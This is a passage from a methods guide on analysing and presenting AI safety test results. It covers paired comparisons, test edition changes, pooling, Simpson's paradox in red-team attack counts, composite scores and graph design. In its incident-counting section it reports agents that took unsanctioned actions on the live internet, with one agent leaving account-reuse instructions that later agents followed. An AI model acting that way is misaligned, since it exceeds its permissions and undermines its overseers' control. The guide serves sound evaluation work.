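$$\hat d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE}(\hat d) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If the average has not changed, a switch is as likely to go one way as the other. McNemar's test (McNemar, 1947) checks whether the switches are split more unevenly than chance would explain. The table has 20 switches in each direction, so there is no sign of a change in the average.

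Now suppose that 5 requests become unsafe and 17 become safe, while 13 stay unsafe and 165 stay safe. The unsafe rate falls from 15% to 9%. The exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.017, and the interval for the fall runs from about 1.5 to 10.5 points. If the testers had kept only the totals, 30 of 200 and 18 of 200, Fisher's test would have given a p-value of about 0.09. Pairing the results by request gives a clearer answer because it removes the variation in difficulty between requests.

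Comparing versions item by item can also show where an improvement came from. About 15% of the tasks behind METR's time horizons are public, so a new model might have seen them in training. In March 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons without these tasks. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR then compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 on each public task and traced almost all of the drop to a handful of machine learning research tasks. On one of them, the success rate had risen from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6.

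Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the research tasks. METR suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can move the result. Either way, Opus 4.6's lead over Opus 4.5 depends heavily on those few tasks, which readers could not have learned from the two overall horizons alone.

### When the test changes

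Tests have to change as models become too capable for them to measure. Mythos Preview showed this ceiling effect when it succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks in AISI's short-task suite, even with the token limit. But scores from a new edition of a test can't be compared directly with earlier ones. To keep the series of results interpretable, testers can run some models on both editions, re-score old responses where only the marking has changed, and clearly show where the edition changed.

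METR did most of this in January 2026, when it moved from edition 1.0 of its time horizon test to edition 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. It then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that already had a time horizon. Some of the results, in minutes, were:

| Model | Edition 1.0 | Edition 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
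| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Mixing editions can produce a result that neither edition supports. Opus 4.5's horizon is 2.1 times GPT-5's in edition 1.0 and 1.5 times in edition 1.1, but someone who took GPT-5's old value and Opus 4.5's new one would get 2.3 times. No single factor could convert between the editions, because the changes range from −57% to +55%. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time is also shorter, at 165 days in edition 1.0 and 131 in edition 1.1, although the two editions cover slightly different sets of models.

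Most of the new values lie within the old confidence intervals, but this is a weak check. METR points out that those intervals allow for a completely new set of tasks, whereas the two editions have many tasks in common. Their estimates should therefore differ much less than the intervals allow. A paired comparison on the shared tasks is stricter, and METR used one to compare Vivaria with Inspect. METR concludes that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the new edition estimates a slightly different quantity. It considers the better tasks worth that drawback.

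Testers should do the overlap runs while they still have access to the old models. METR could not re-estimate some models because they were no longer publicly available, and others because they would have needed large changes to the software. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, it reused the old values in the new trend and marked those points on the graph with both editions' colours. It ran two other models on the new tasks before their developer retired them, though only with the old software.

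Companies' safety documents have the same problem. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across its system cards because its policies, graders and datasets change. If the grader changes, OpenAI could re-score the older model's saved responses, but if the dataset changes, it would have to run the older model again. A new policy may change what counts as a violation, and therefore the estimand, so the old results would need to be re-scored under the new definition or reported as a separate series. Outsiders can't do any of this without the saved responses or the old model, so they should compare models only where both were evaluated with the same edition of the test.

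### METR's correction of March 2026

A series can also break when nobody has changed the test or run a model again. METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's results:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation also included a penalty on steep curves, a technique called regularization. METR judged this to be a mistake, because the penalty made every curve slightly too shallow.

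The penalty's effect depended on how capable the model was. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so few results show where its success rate drops to 50%. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which made strong models' horizons too long. Weak models' horizons tended to be too short, and those of models in between changed little. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

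Aigazine gave METR's original estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. The corrected estimate is just under 12 hours, about 17% lower. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the new interval as 5 to 66 hours.

The correction matters even though it is small compared with either interval. Both estimates use the same runs, so the sampling error that the intervals describe cannot explain the gap between them. The mistake also inflated the estimates for the strongest models most, which made progress look faster than it was. Comparing Opus 4.6's corrected 12 hours with the 320 minutes that METR published for Opus 4.5 in January mixes a corrected value with an uncorrected one.

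METR recalculated the horizons for all the models and entered the correction in the dated log on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. But the edition number remained 1.1, so a horizon labelled "1.1" could come from before or after the fix. Anyone who quotes one should give the date of the estimate as well as the edition. The same applies to choices such as how to score cheating, which can also change a horizon without any new runs.

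Another break followed in November 2026, when METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Its results can be joined to the earlier line only if the same models have results on both sets of tasks.

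### Changes that nobody announces

Outside testers usually reach a commercial model through an API (application programming interface), which passes their requests to the company's computers. The company can replace the model or its filters without changing the name that testers see. Even a known change may not appear in the name. Both checkpoints in the cyber range were called Claude Mythos Preview, and AISI notes that later iterations of one model can meaningfully change its estimates. METR labels its measurement "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", so readers can at least tell that there may be a later version.

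AISI's early post recommends considering new tests after significant changes to a released system, such as added tools or a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). It also mentions outside advances, because new agent software can bring out abilities in a model that has not changed. To detect changes they don't know about, testers can send the same small set of requests at regular intervals and count how many verdicts switch.

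Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that item response theory can be used to detect when a company has changed the model behind an API. They also found that about ten items, chosen based on each model's earlier answers, were enough to estimate its full score on several benchmarks. This cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%, which would make frequent checks affordable.

A sudden rise in switches can also come from a change in the judge, which may be a commercial model behind an API. Testers can check this by having the judge mark last month's saved responses again. If its verdicts have changed by more than they normally do between repeats, the judge is at least part of the cause.

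A results record should give the dates when testing started and ended, because a company could update the model partway through. METR's time horizon evaluations involve about 1,000 runs and typically take at least one to two weeks, and the results may be published long after testing begins. If the testers ran the items in random order and logged the time of each run, they can check for a sudden change in scores between earlier and later runs.

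Results from different versions should not be averaged as if they came from one model. Combining the results of the two Mythos Preview checkpoints gives 9 of 20, or 45%, but that figure depends on how many attempts AISI gave each. With 90 more attempts on the earlier checkpoint and the same success rates, the total would be 36 of 110, or 33%. The p-value of 0.37 does not justify combining the results either, because the test was too small to show that the checkpoints are alike.

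## Deciding when not to pool results

Whether to pool results depends mainly on what they measure and what the average is for. Many averages of safety results, like the combined rate for the two Mythos Preview checkpoints, depend on which tests evaluators happened to run and how often, and a statistical test for heterogeneity will not reveal this.

The questions below are meant to be answered in order. A "no" to question 1 rules out pooling, but testers can often fix the problem behind a "no" to question 2 or 3.

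| Question | What a "no" rules out |
|---|---|
| 1. Do the results share an estimand? | Any average presented as an estimate. Report each result with the question it answers |
| 2. Are the judges and attempt budgets compatible? | Averaging the published rates. Re-score or recount the saved responses first |
| 3. Are the data independent? | Adding up the counts and using an ordinary interval. Keep one result per independent set of data, or model the dependence |
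| 4. Is there a population that the average would describe? | Any claim beyond the tests in hand |
| 5. Does somebody have a decision that needs the average? | Putting the average in the summary. Show the separate results |

In another chapter of the Cochrane handbook, *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) address question 3 by allowing each study or other independent unit to contribute only one result. Six scores that a company publishes from one set of responses therefore count as one result.

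Question 4 matters because every average implies a population, even if nobody chose that population. An equal-weight average across three models describes the average result for users who pick one of the three at random, and such users may not exist.

As an example for question 5, an insurer that covers 20 chatbots with equal numbers of conversations can estimate the total number of failures from the average failure rate, even if the individual rates range from 1% to 30%. A bank buying one of those chatbots needs that chatbot's own rate.

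### Heterogeneity does not settle the question

High heterogeneity alone does not rule out pooling, since an average of very different rates can still be useful, as it is to the insurer. Reviewers often give heterogeneity as a reason to leave out a meta-analysis, but McKenzie and Brennan advise them to consider one anyway. They suggest checking the data for errors, looking for an explanation, and presenting a prediction interval alongside a random-effects average. They also warn that an average can mislead, particularly when some effects are harmful and others beneficial. The map-reduce scaffold's effects on sycophancy are an example.

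Low heterogeneity alone does not justify pooling results. If one model has a 12% success rate on a single attempt and another has a 12% success rate within 100 attempts, the figures match but measure different things.

Results can be unsuitable for pooling even when they are identical. In the comparison of agent benchmarks, ten of eleven models resisted all 50 attacks in InjecAgent. Each model's 0 in 50 is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 7%. Pooling the ten results gives 0 in 500, which lowers that limit to 0.7%. But all ten models took the same 50-attack test, so the total contains far less information than 500 separate attacks would. The pooled limit also applies to the average of the ten models, while the evidence on any one model a buyer chooses still allows a rate of about 7%.

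### An average of three judges

In the three-judge study, keyword matching counted the translation attack as a success in 144 of 150 cases, the classifier in 94 and the AI judge in 4. Adding these up gives 242 of 450, or 53.8%, with an ordinary 95% interval from 49% to 58%.

This number doesn't estimate any single quantity, because keyword matching measures whether a model refused and the AI judge measures whether the answer was useful. The results therefore fail question 1. They also fail question 3, because the 450 marks cover only 150 cases, each counted three times.

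The average depends on which judges happened to be available. It would be 32.7% without keyword matching and 64.3% with a second keyword list that gave the same verdicts as the first, both well outside the interval. A random-effects model would produce a wider interval, but the average would be just as meaningless.

### When the total reverses the comparison

Totals can also mislead when one judge has marked everything correctly. Suppose testers send two chatbots 1,000 attacks each, but in different proportions:

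| Attack type | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 4 of 200 (2%) | 48 of 800 (6%) |
| Jailbreaks over several messages | 240 of 800 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Total | 244 of 1,000 (24.4%) | 128 of 1,000 (12.8%) |

Chatbot A resists both types of attack better than B does, and neither difference is easy to put down to chance. Yet A's total success rate for the attacker is almost twice B's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens because a total is a weighted average of the rows, and the weights differ:

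$$\text{A: } 0.2\times 2\% + 0.8\times 30\% = 24.4\%, \qquad \text{B: } 0.8\times 6\% + 0.2\times 40\% = 12.8\%.$$

Most of the attacks on chatbot A were jailbreaks, which work more often than direct requests on either chatbot. Red-teaming can easily produce this pattern, because testers move on to stronger attacks when direct requests fail, so the more resistant model faces a larger share of strong attacks.

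The remedy is to weight the attack types the same way for both chatbots. If 80% of attacks in real use are direct requests, the rates are 7.6% for A and 12.8% for B. With equal numbers of each type, they are 16% and 23%. A does better under any shared mix because it does better in both rows. If each chatbot had done better in one row, the order would depend on the mix, and a report should state the mix at which the order changes.

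The rows should group results by something the testers chose, such as the type of attack. Splitting the results by something the model did, such as how long it refused before complying, can create a reversal as easily as remove one.

### Fifty passes and one failure

If a chatbot refuses all 50 fraud requests in a benchmark and a red team then gets it to explain how to launder money, the results should not be pooled into a failure rate of 1 in 51, or 2%. The red team's request was not drawn at random from the population of requests the benchmark samples, so including it cannot improve the estimate of the failure rate in that population. The red team's single success is also enough to show that some request can get the chatbot to help with fraud. If testers added 950 more requests and the chatbot refused them all, the pooled rate would fall to 0.1%, but the red team's method would work as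 well as before.

The benchmark result is compatible with the red team's success even if both used requests of the same kind. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the requests are independent, the chance of no failures in $n$ requests is $(1-p)^n$. The upper end of an exact 95% interval is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 2.5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.025^{1/n}.$$

| Requests, all refused | Upper limit for the true failure rate |
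|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1% |
| 300 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% |
| 3,000 | 0.12% |

A quick approximation is 3.7 divided by the number of requests. Many people use 3 divided by that number, which gives a one-sided 95% limit (6% for 50 requests).

If the true failure rate is 1%, the chatbot has a 61% chance of passing all 50 benchmark requests, while a red team that makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. Real red teams do better because they look for weak points and build on what they learn. They may also use kinds of request that the benchmark never sampled, such as long role-plays. The 7% limit does not apply to those requests, and adding a thousand more benchmark requests would not change that.

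Both results therefore belong in the report, side by side. One is that there were no failures in 50 requests of a stated kind, which puts an upper limit of about 7% on the failure rate. The other is that one method has been shown to work, reported with the effort it took to find.

### What counts as one failure

Before pooling counts of incidents, testers have to decide what to count. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026, on the agents that took unsanctioned action on the live internet, gives enough detail to calculate several rates from the same events:

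| Unit | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per run | 19 in 122 runs | 0.16 per run |
| Runs with at least one action | 10 of 122 | 8% |
| Mythos 5 runs with at least one action | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol runs with at least one action | 1 of 35 | 3% |
| Models with at least one action | 2 of 7 | 29% |

One run can contain several actions, so 19 actions in 122 runs does not mean that 16% of runs went wrong. AISI describes the actions as a few connected behaviours that arose mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one agent, so they are not separate incidents.

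The runs are not fully independent, because one agent left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. An ordinary confidence interval around 9 of 43 assumes independent runs, so it would be too narrow.

### The mean, the worst case and severity

When a test covers several kinds of harm, the mean failure rate treats them all as equally bad. Two obvious alternatives are to report the worst category or to weight each category by its severity. In the following invented results, the choice changes which chatbot looks safer:

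| | Severity weight | Chatbot A fails | Chatbot B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 1 | 12% | 3% |
| Fraud | 10 | 4% | 4% |
| Weapons | 100 | 1% | 3% |
| Mean | | 5.7% | 3.3% |
| Worst category | | 12% | 4% |
| Severity-weighted sum | | 1.52 | 3.43 |

B does better on the mean and on the worst category, but A does better once severity is taken into account. The worst category is an odd guide here because A fails most often on insults. "Worst" should refer to the failure that would do the most damage, which may not be the most frequent one.

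The worst observed rate is also too high on average, because the highest of several noisy results is likely to be high partly by chance. Suppose a chatbot has a true failure rate of 5% in all ten categories of a test, with 20 requests in each. The highest of the ten observed rates will average about 13%. With more categories, the highest observed rate will tend to be higher still for the same chatbot. Testers can correct for this by running fresh requests in the worst category and reporting the new rate.

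Severity weighting comes closest to how engineers treat risk, as severity multiplied by likelihood, but defensible weights are hard to find. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of 210 safety benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels, for example from earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 rely on their authors' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. It is often unclear whether going from 1 to 2 on a severity scale means the same increase in harm as going from 4 to 5.

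A break-even weight avoids some of this difficulty. In the table, A's failure rate is 9 points higher on insults, B's is 2 points higher on weapons, and fraud makes no difference. If an insult failure has a weight of 1, A is safer whenever a weapons failure has a weight above 4.5. Readers who disagree about whether the weight should be 20 or 2,000 can still agree that A is safer.

How often people make each kind of request matters too. Yu and colleagues combined benchmark failure rates with estimates of how common such requests are in real use, and found that systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in implied risk.

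Some benchmarks grade individual responses instead of whole categories. AIR 2024, which Yu and colleagues examine as a case study, gives 0 for harmful compliance, 0.5 for an ambiguous response and 1 for a refusal. Its main score is the share of responses that received a 1, so it doesn't distinguish ambiguous responses from harmful ones. Suppose two models each refused 89% of requests, but one gave ambiguous responses to the rest and the other gave harmful ones. Their main scores would be equal, although their average grades would be 0.945 and 0.89. Reporting the share of responses at each grade would show the difference.

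### Composite scores

A composite score combines results from tests of different things into one number, using chosen weights. It fails question 1 by design, so it should not be read as an estimate of a failure rate, but it can still be useful. A buyer comparing 40 products can use it to draw up a shortlist, and a policymaker can follow a broad trend without reading a dozen tables. Publishing the formula also lets others criticise the value judgements in it, whereas someone who skims twelve separate scores weights them in a way nobody else can check.

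In Solanke's catalogue, some composite scores weight every part equally, while others weight parts by domain or difficulty. Some compare models on the most important part first and use the next only to break ties, and others make the score depend on a check for cheating. A reader who sees only the headline number cannot tell which method produced it.

In most weighted averages, a good result on one part compensates for a bad result on another. NESSiE, a benchmark in Solanke's catalogue, pairs a task in which the model must withhold information with one in which it must provide it. A program that refuses everything would score 100% for safety and 0% for helpfulness, which average to 50%. NESSiE's joint score counts a pair only if the model gets both tasks right, so this program would score zero.

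Weights can also be misleading in themselves, as the scores from the agent benchmarks show. Take AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, on which lower scores are better. GPT-5.4 scored 0.04 and 0.24, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.06 and 0.12. If AgentHarm has a weight of $w$ and ODCV-Bench has the rest, Opus has the better composite when

$$0.06w+0.12(1-w) < 0.04w+0.24(1-w),$$

which holds for any $w$ below 0.86. None of the other nine models can beat both of these under any weights, because GPT-5.4 does at least as well as each of them on both tests. For these two tests, then, the leader is fairly insensitive to the weighting.

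Adding AgentDojo at equal weight puts Qwen 3.5 Plus first and drops Opus to fourth. AgentDojo has only a third of the nominal weight, but it largely decides the order because its scores have the widest spread. They range from 0.40 to 1.00, while ten of the eleven models score between 0.04 and 0.20 on AgentHarm. The AgentDojo column may also run in the wrong direction, which a reader couldn't tell from the composite. If it does, correcting it would put Opus back in first place.

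Anyone who publishes a composite ranking can test it in a few steps:

1. Show the parts and the range of scores on each, so that readers can see which part drives the order.
2. Look for models that are at least as good as a rival on every part. No choice of weights can reverse those comparisons.
3. For the remaining pairs, recalculate with weights that different users would defend, and give the weight at which the order changes.
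4. Leave out one part at a time.

If the leader changes under reasonable weights, the report should name the models that could come first and the priorities that would favour each.

### Measurement trees in NIST's pilot

NIST has tried a composite measure that still shows its components. Its pilot evaluation, ARIA 0.1 (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), covered seven applications from five organisations. NIST AI 700-2 (NIST, 2025) describes three kinds of test. In model testing, the application receives a fixed set of prompts. In red-teaming, people try to make it break its rules, such as a rule against revealing the ending of a television series. In field testing, people use it as they might in everyday life. Trained annotators then answered questions about the dialogues, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

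A measurement tree combines these answers. As Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain, the individual data points sit at the bottom, and each node above them summarises the nodes beneath it by a stated rule. In the pilot, the lower levels use means and some medians, and the top takes the maximum. All scores run from 0 to 10, and higher means riskier. NIST published three examples:

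| | A: travel planning | B: television without spoilers | C: meal planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Top score (maximum) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each covers a different application performing a different task. Comparing the rows within a column is more informative. Each application has its highest score on a different kind of test, so a developer who relied on only one kind would have missed the main problem in two of the three applications.

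Taking the maximum at the top of the tree prevents a good score on one branch from offsetting a bad score on another. An average would have given C a score of 4.16 and hidden the gap between model testing and field testing. But the maximum also keeps any noise in the worst branch's score. C's 6.30 is the mean of five annotation scores from 4.24 to 9.00, and Greenberg and colleagues note that the high ones come from small samples. The scripted test for meal planning had eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. The score may reflect real faults that ordinary users missed, or prompts that do not resemble ordinary use.

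Because NIST published the lower levels of the tree and not just the composite, a reader can check how much the aggregation rules matter. Five questionnaire scores from B's field testers were 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0.00. The tree uses their median, 5.00. Using their mean, 3.33, would lower the field-testing score from 4.29 to 3.46 and the top score to 3.55, and red-teaming would replace field testing as the worst branch.

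Greenberg and colleagues also define when one tree ranks below another. The two must have the same structure and rules, and every node in one must be at or below the matching node in the other. If some nodes are higher in one tree and some are higher in the other, the trees can't be ranked, which is the same caution as in step 2 above. Until the method can represent uncertainty, they consider trees better suited to describing a model than to ranking models.

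The ARIA pilot leaves the decision to the user. According to its design document, NIST does not define thresholds or recommend metrics for others to use. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that ARIA is not a certification scheme and that later versions will let agencies adjust the scores to their own risk tolerance. Adjustable scores would suit buyers with different priorities, but two agencies could then publish different scores for the same application. Each would therefore need to publish its weights.

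### Summaries without an average

The safest alternative to pooling is a stratified table without a total. If the table has too many rows to take in, there are a few other summaries that require less information than a meta-analysis.

A range and a median show how far the results spread. For the DeepInception attack on three models, the summary would be "30% to 50%, median 32%". McKenzie and Brennan recommend this kind of summary when results lack usable standard errors. Its weakness is that it gives a test with 20 items as much weight as one with 2,000.

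A direction-of-effect count suits tests that use different scales. Suppose ten independent tests compare a chatbot before and after an update, some by refusal rate and others by a severity score. The analyst counts how many tests the new version did better on and how many it did worse on. This count ignores p-values and the size of each difference, so it cannot show how large the improvement is. If the update made no difference, each direction would be equally likely, so the analyst can use a sign test to check whether the split is more uneven than chance would plausibly produce. With 8 of 10 tests in favour of the update, the p-value is 0.11, and the Wilson interval for the share of such tests that favour it runs from 49% to 94%.

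Analysts can also combine p-values, for example by Fisher's method, but this only assesses whether there is an effect in at least one of the tests, which is rarely what readers of a safety report want to know.

McKenzie and Brennan point out that if studies are too diverse for a meta-analysis, they are also too diverse for these alternative methods. Counting how many results improved or worsened across tests of fraud, bias and hacking answers only the vague question of whether the update tends to help on whatever these tests measure. If the tests are seriously biased, McKenzie and Brennan recommend presenting the results in a structured table without synthesizing them.

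Counting how many tests found a statistically significant difference is a common shortcut, and it is worse than all of these. Suppose that in each of ten independent tests the old version fails on 10 of 50 requests and the new one on 5 of 50. No single test can rule out chance, but all ten point the same way, for which the sign test gives a p-value of 0.002. A count of significant results would be 0 out of 10, which could be mistaken for strong evidence that the update did nothing. If the tests also pass the five questions, pooling them gives 100 failures in 500 against 50 in 500, a fall of 10 percentage points with an interval from about 6 to 14.

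The shortcut fails because it treats "too small to tell" as "no difference". More tests do not help, since McKenzie and Brennan cite a finding by Hedges and Vevea that the chance of detecting a real effect this way falls towards zero as studies accumulate, unless the studies are large and the effects at least moderate. A phrase such as "most tests found no difference" is often an undeclared count of this kind.

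For reviews that do without meta-analysis, medical researchers have a reporting guideline, SWiM, which Campbell, McKenzie and colleagues (2020) set out in *Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM) in systematic reviews*. They estimated that 32% of reviews of health interventions do no meta-analysis, and noted that such reviews often fail to describe their methods or to link their conclusions to the data. SWiM covers the effects of interventions, so its closest match in AI safety is a set of tests of a safeguard or an update. Its nine items carry over with little change:

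| SWiM item | What a report on safety tests would state |
|---|---|
| 1. Grouping | Which tests belong together and why, and any change to the planned groups |
| 2. Common metric | The measure used for every test, such as a difference in failure rate, and any conversions |
| 3. Synthesis method | Range, direction count or other method, and why a meta-analysis was not possible |
| 4. Priority | The rule for giving some tests more prominence, such as independent testers first |
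| 5. Heterogeneity | How the analyst looked for reasons why results differ, and whether this was planned |
| 6. Certainty | How the analyst judged the strength of the evidence |
| 7. Presentation | The tables and graphs used, and what determines the order of the tests |
| 8. Results | The finding for each comparison, in words that fit the question, with the tests behind it |
| 9. Limitations | What the method and the grouping prevent the report from concluding |

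Item 4 deserves the most care when results conflict, because a company with one flattering and one unflattering test result can always find a reason afterwards to lead with the flattering one. Campbell and colleagues therefore recommend setting the criteria in advance.

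## Choosing and drawing the graph

Most readers will see test results in a graph, whether or not anyone has pooled them. Each kind of graph suits a different question, so the choice depends on what the reader wants to know.

| What the reader wants to know | Graph |
|---|---|
| How large is each result, how certain is it, and what is the average, if one is valid? | Forest plot |
| How do a few models compare on tests that measure different things? | Dot plots on aligned scales, with a panel for each test |
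| Is there a pattern in a large grid of models and tests? | Heatmap |
| Do the tests put the models in the same order? | Rank chart, or a correlation matrix if there are many tests |
| What changed between two versions or two conditions? | Slope chart |
| How much does extra effort help an attacker? | Success against number of attempts |
| Would the conclusion survive another reasonable analysis? | A row for each defensible choice |

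### The forest plot

A forest plot gives every result its own row, with a marker at the estimate and a horizontal line for the interval. For the DeepInception attack on three small models, the rows would be:

| Row | Marker | 95% interval | Text beside the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Square at 30% | 19% to 44% | 15 of 50 |
| Vicuna 7B | Square at 32% | 21% to 46% | 16 of 50 |
| Qwen3 8B | Square at 50% | 37% to 63% | 25 of 50 |
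| Average | Diamond centred on 37% | 26% to 50% (the diamond's tips) | Random effects, 3 models |
| Similar new model | None | 8% to 81% (thin bar) | Prediction interval |

The area of each square is proportional to that result's weight in the average. If all the squares were the same size, the least precise tests would stand out most, because they have the longest lines. Three tests are too few for a dependable prediction interval, so a real report should leave the bottom row out or label it as a warning.

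Rows belong under headings that the testers chose in advance, such as the type of attack. Sorting the rows by result helps readers find the extremes, but it can make random variation look like a steady trend, which alphabetical order avoids.

If pooling is invalid, the graph should keep the rows and omit the diamond. For the translation attack, where the three judges gave very different counts, each judge's results go under a heading that describes what that judge measures. A note replaces the diamond: "Not combined: the judges measure different things." Meta-analysis software often adds a diamond by default, so whoever draws the graph has to switch it off.

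A good way to compare two versions of a model is to plot the difference between them, with one row per test and a vertical line at zero. *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (2020) notes that experts often recommend this over comparing two separate intervals by eye, although scientific papers commonly show them.

### How people read error bars

Readers can badly misjudge a graph even when every number in it is right. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) showed 2,351 online participants a game in which two equally skilled players slide boulders across ice for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Individual slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would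 win only 57% of the time.

Some participants saw confidence intervals for the two averages, which extended about 1 metre either side and were clearly separate. Others saw intervals for individual slides, which extended about 30 metres either side and overlapped almost completely. With captions that matched the graphs, the first group put the chance of winning at 86% and the second at 67%. The first group would pay 80 Ice Dollars for the boulder and the second 50, although the advantage was worth only 17.50 on average. When the captions described both kinds of interval, the prices were closer, at 72 and 54.

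In a second experiment, Hofman and colleagues kept the confidence intervals but stretched the axis to cover the range of individual slides. The average offer fell from 88 to 70, while people who saw the intervals for individual slides offered 52.

Experts make the same mistake as these participants, who were members of the public judging an invented game. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, reports three experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. They could overestimate treatment effects considerably when they saw only the uncertainty of the average, and their judgements were more accurate when they also saw the spread of outcomes.

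A safety graph can plot the separate results as faint dots behind the average. If a model's average failure rate over 40 kinds of request is 8%, with a narrow interval, the dots may still show a few kinds on which it fails half the time.

Some readers also misread bars that show averages. According to *Replacing bar graphs of continuous data with more informative graphics*, one in five people mistake the end of such a bar for the highest value in the data. People also tend to think that values inside a bar are more likely than values just above it, and in an experiment in *Estimating Bar Graph Averages*, adding a confidence interval did not reduce this bias. This evidence concerns averages of continuous measurements, such as severity ratings. A bar is a more natural way to show a simple failure rate, as long as it starts at zero. Dots work for both averages and failure rates, and their axis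 can start anywhere.

Unlabelled error bars are ambiguous because people use them for several quantities. Hofman and colleagues cite a review of *Nature Methods* articles from 2012 in which 49% of error bars showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations and 5% had no explanation. A bar of one standard error either side is about half as long as a 95% interval, so it makes a result look about twice as precise. Readers can misinterpret even labelled bars. In a survey described in *Revealing undergraduate biology students’ conception of variability and error bars within graphing*, 31.5% of published researchers misjudged significance from error bars that showed confidence intervals or standard errors.

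Any design can mislead some readers. Padilla, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Uncertainty Visualization*, warn that showing uncertainty does not necessarily improve people's judgements. It is therefore worth showing a draft of the graph to a few intended readers and asking them which model is safer and how sure they are.

### Many models and several tests

Dot plots on aligned scales suit a handful of models. Each test has its own panel, with the models always in the same order, and readers compare positions along the axis. Ten models on eight tests would need 80 rows, and a heatmap (a grid of coloured cells) is easier to scan at that size.

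When a heatmap's columns use different measures, colouring each column separately and printing the value in every cell is safer than using one colour scale. A shared scale could give a 20% attack success rate and a severity of 1 out of 5 the same shade because both are a fifth of the way up their ranges, even though they are not equally bad. Colour cannot show intervals, so a heatmap is good for finding patterns but poor for judging whether two models really differ.

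Dementaviciute and colleagues made a good heatmap for their nine persuasion tests. It colours each cell by the model's rank, groups the tests into honest persuasion and manipulation, and adds an orange bar wherever a model refused at least 5% of items. Claude Fable 5.1 ranks in the top two on four of the five honest tests and in the bottom two on all three reliable manipulation tests. The orange bars show where a low rank came with many refusals, but they leave out indirect refusals, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's corrections of false claims, because the researchers could not detect those consistently.

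A rank chart lists the models in order under each test and joins each model's positions with a line. Lines cross where the tests order the models differently. In the same study, Fable 5.1 comes first on two tests and last on another. But ranks don't show how far apart the scores are. On AgentHarm, Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4.20 are one place apart, with rates of 20% and 74%. GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B are four and a half places apart, with rates of 4% and 10%, a gap of three tasks in 50. A rank chart should therefore appear next to the scores, and it should give tied models the same position.

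A slope chart has two columns and a line connecting them for each model. It suits OpenAI's results with and without the Auto-review safeguard, where Sol's line would fall steeply and Astra's would be almost flat. A line can be flat even when individual answers changed, so if both conditions used the same items, it helps to show beside the line how many answers changed in each direction, for example "20 better, 20 worse".

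### Attempts, correlations and alternative analyses

A graph of attack success against number of attempts shows how well a model resists repeated attacks. The prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.5 would supply three points, at one, ten and 100 attempts. A logarithmic axis for attempts spaces these points evenly, so the early ones don't crowd together. The graph should show only the attempt budgets that testers measured, and the line should end at the last one. If every budget uses the same goals and includes the earlier attempts, a best-of-$K$ curve cannot fall, so a dip means a mistake in the data or the calculation. When two models' curves cross, which model is safer depends on the budget, and a single bar for each model would hide this.

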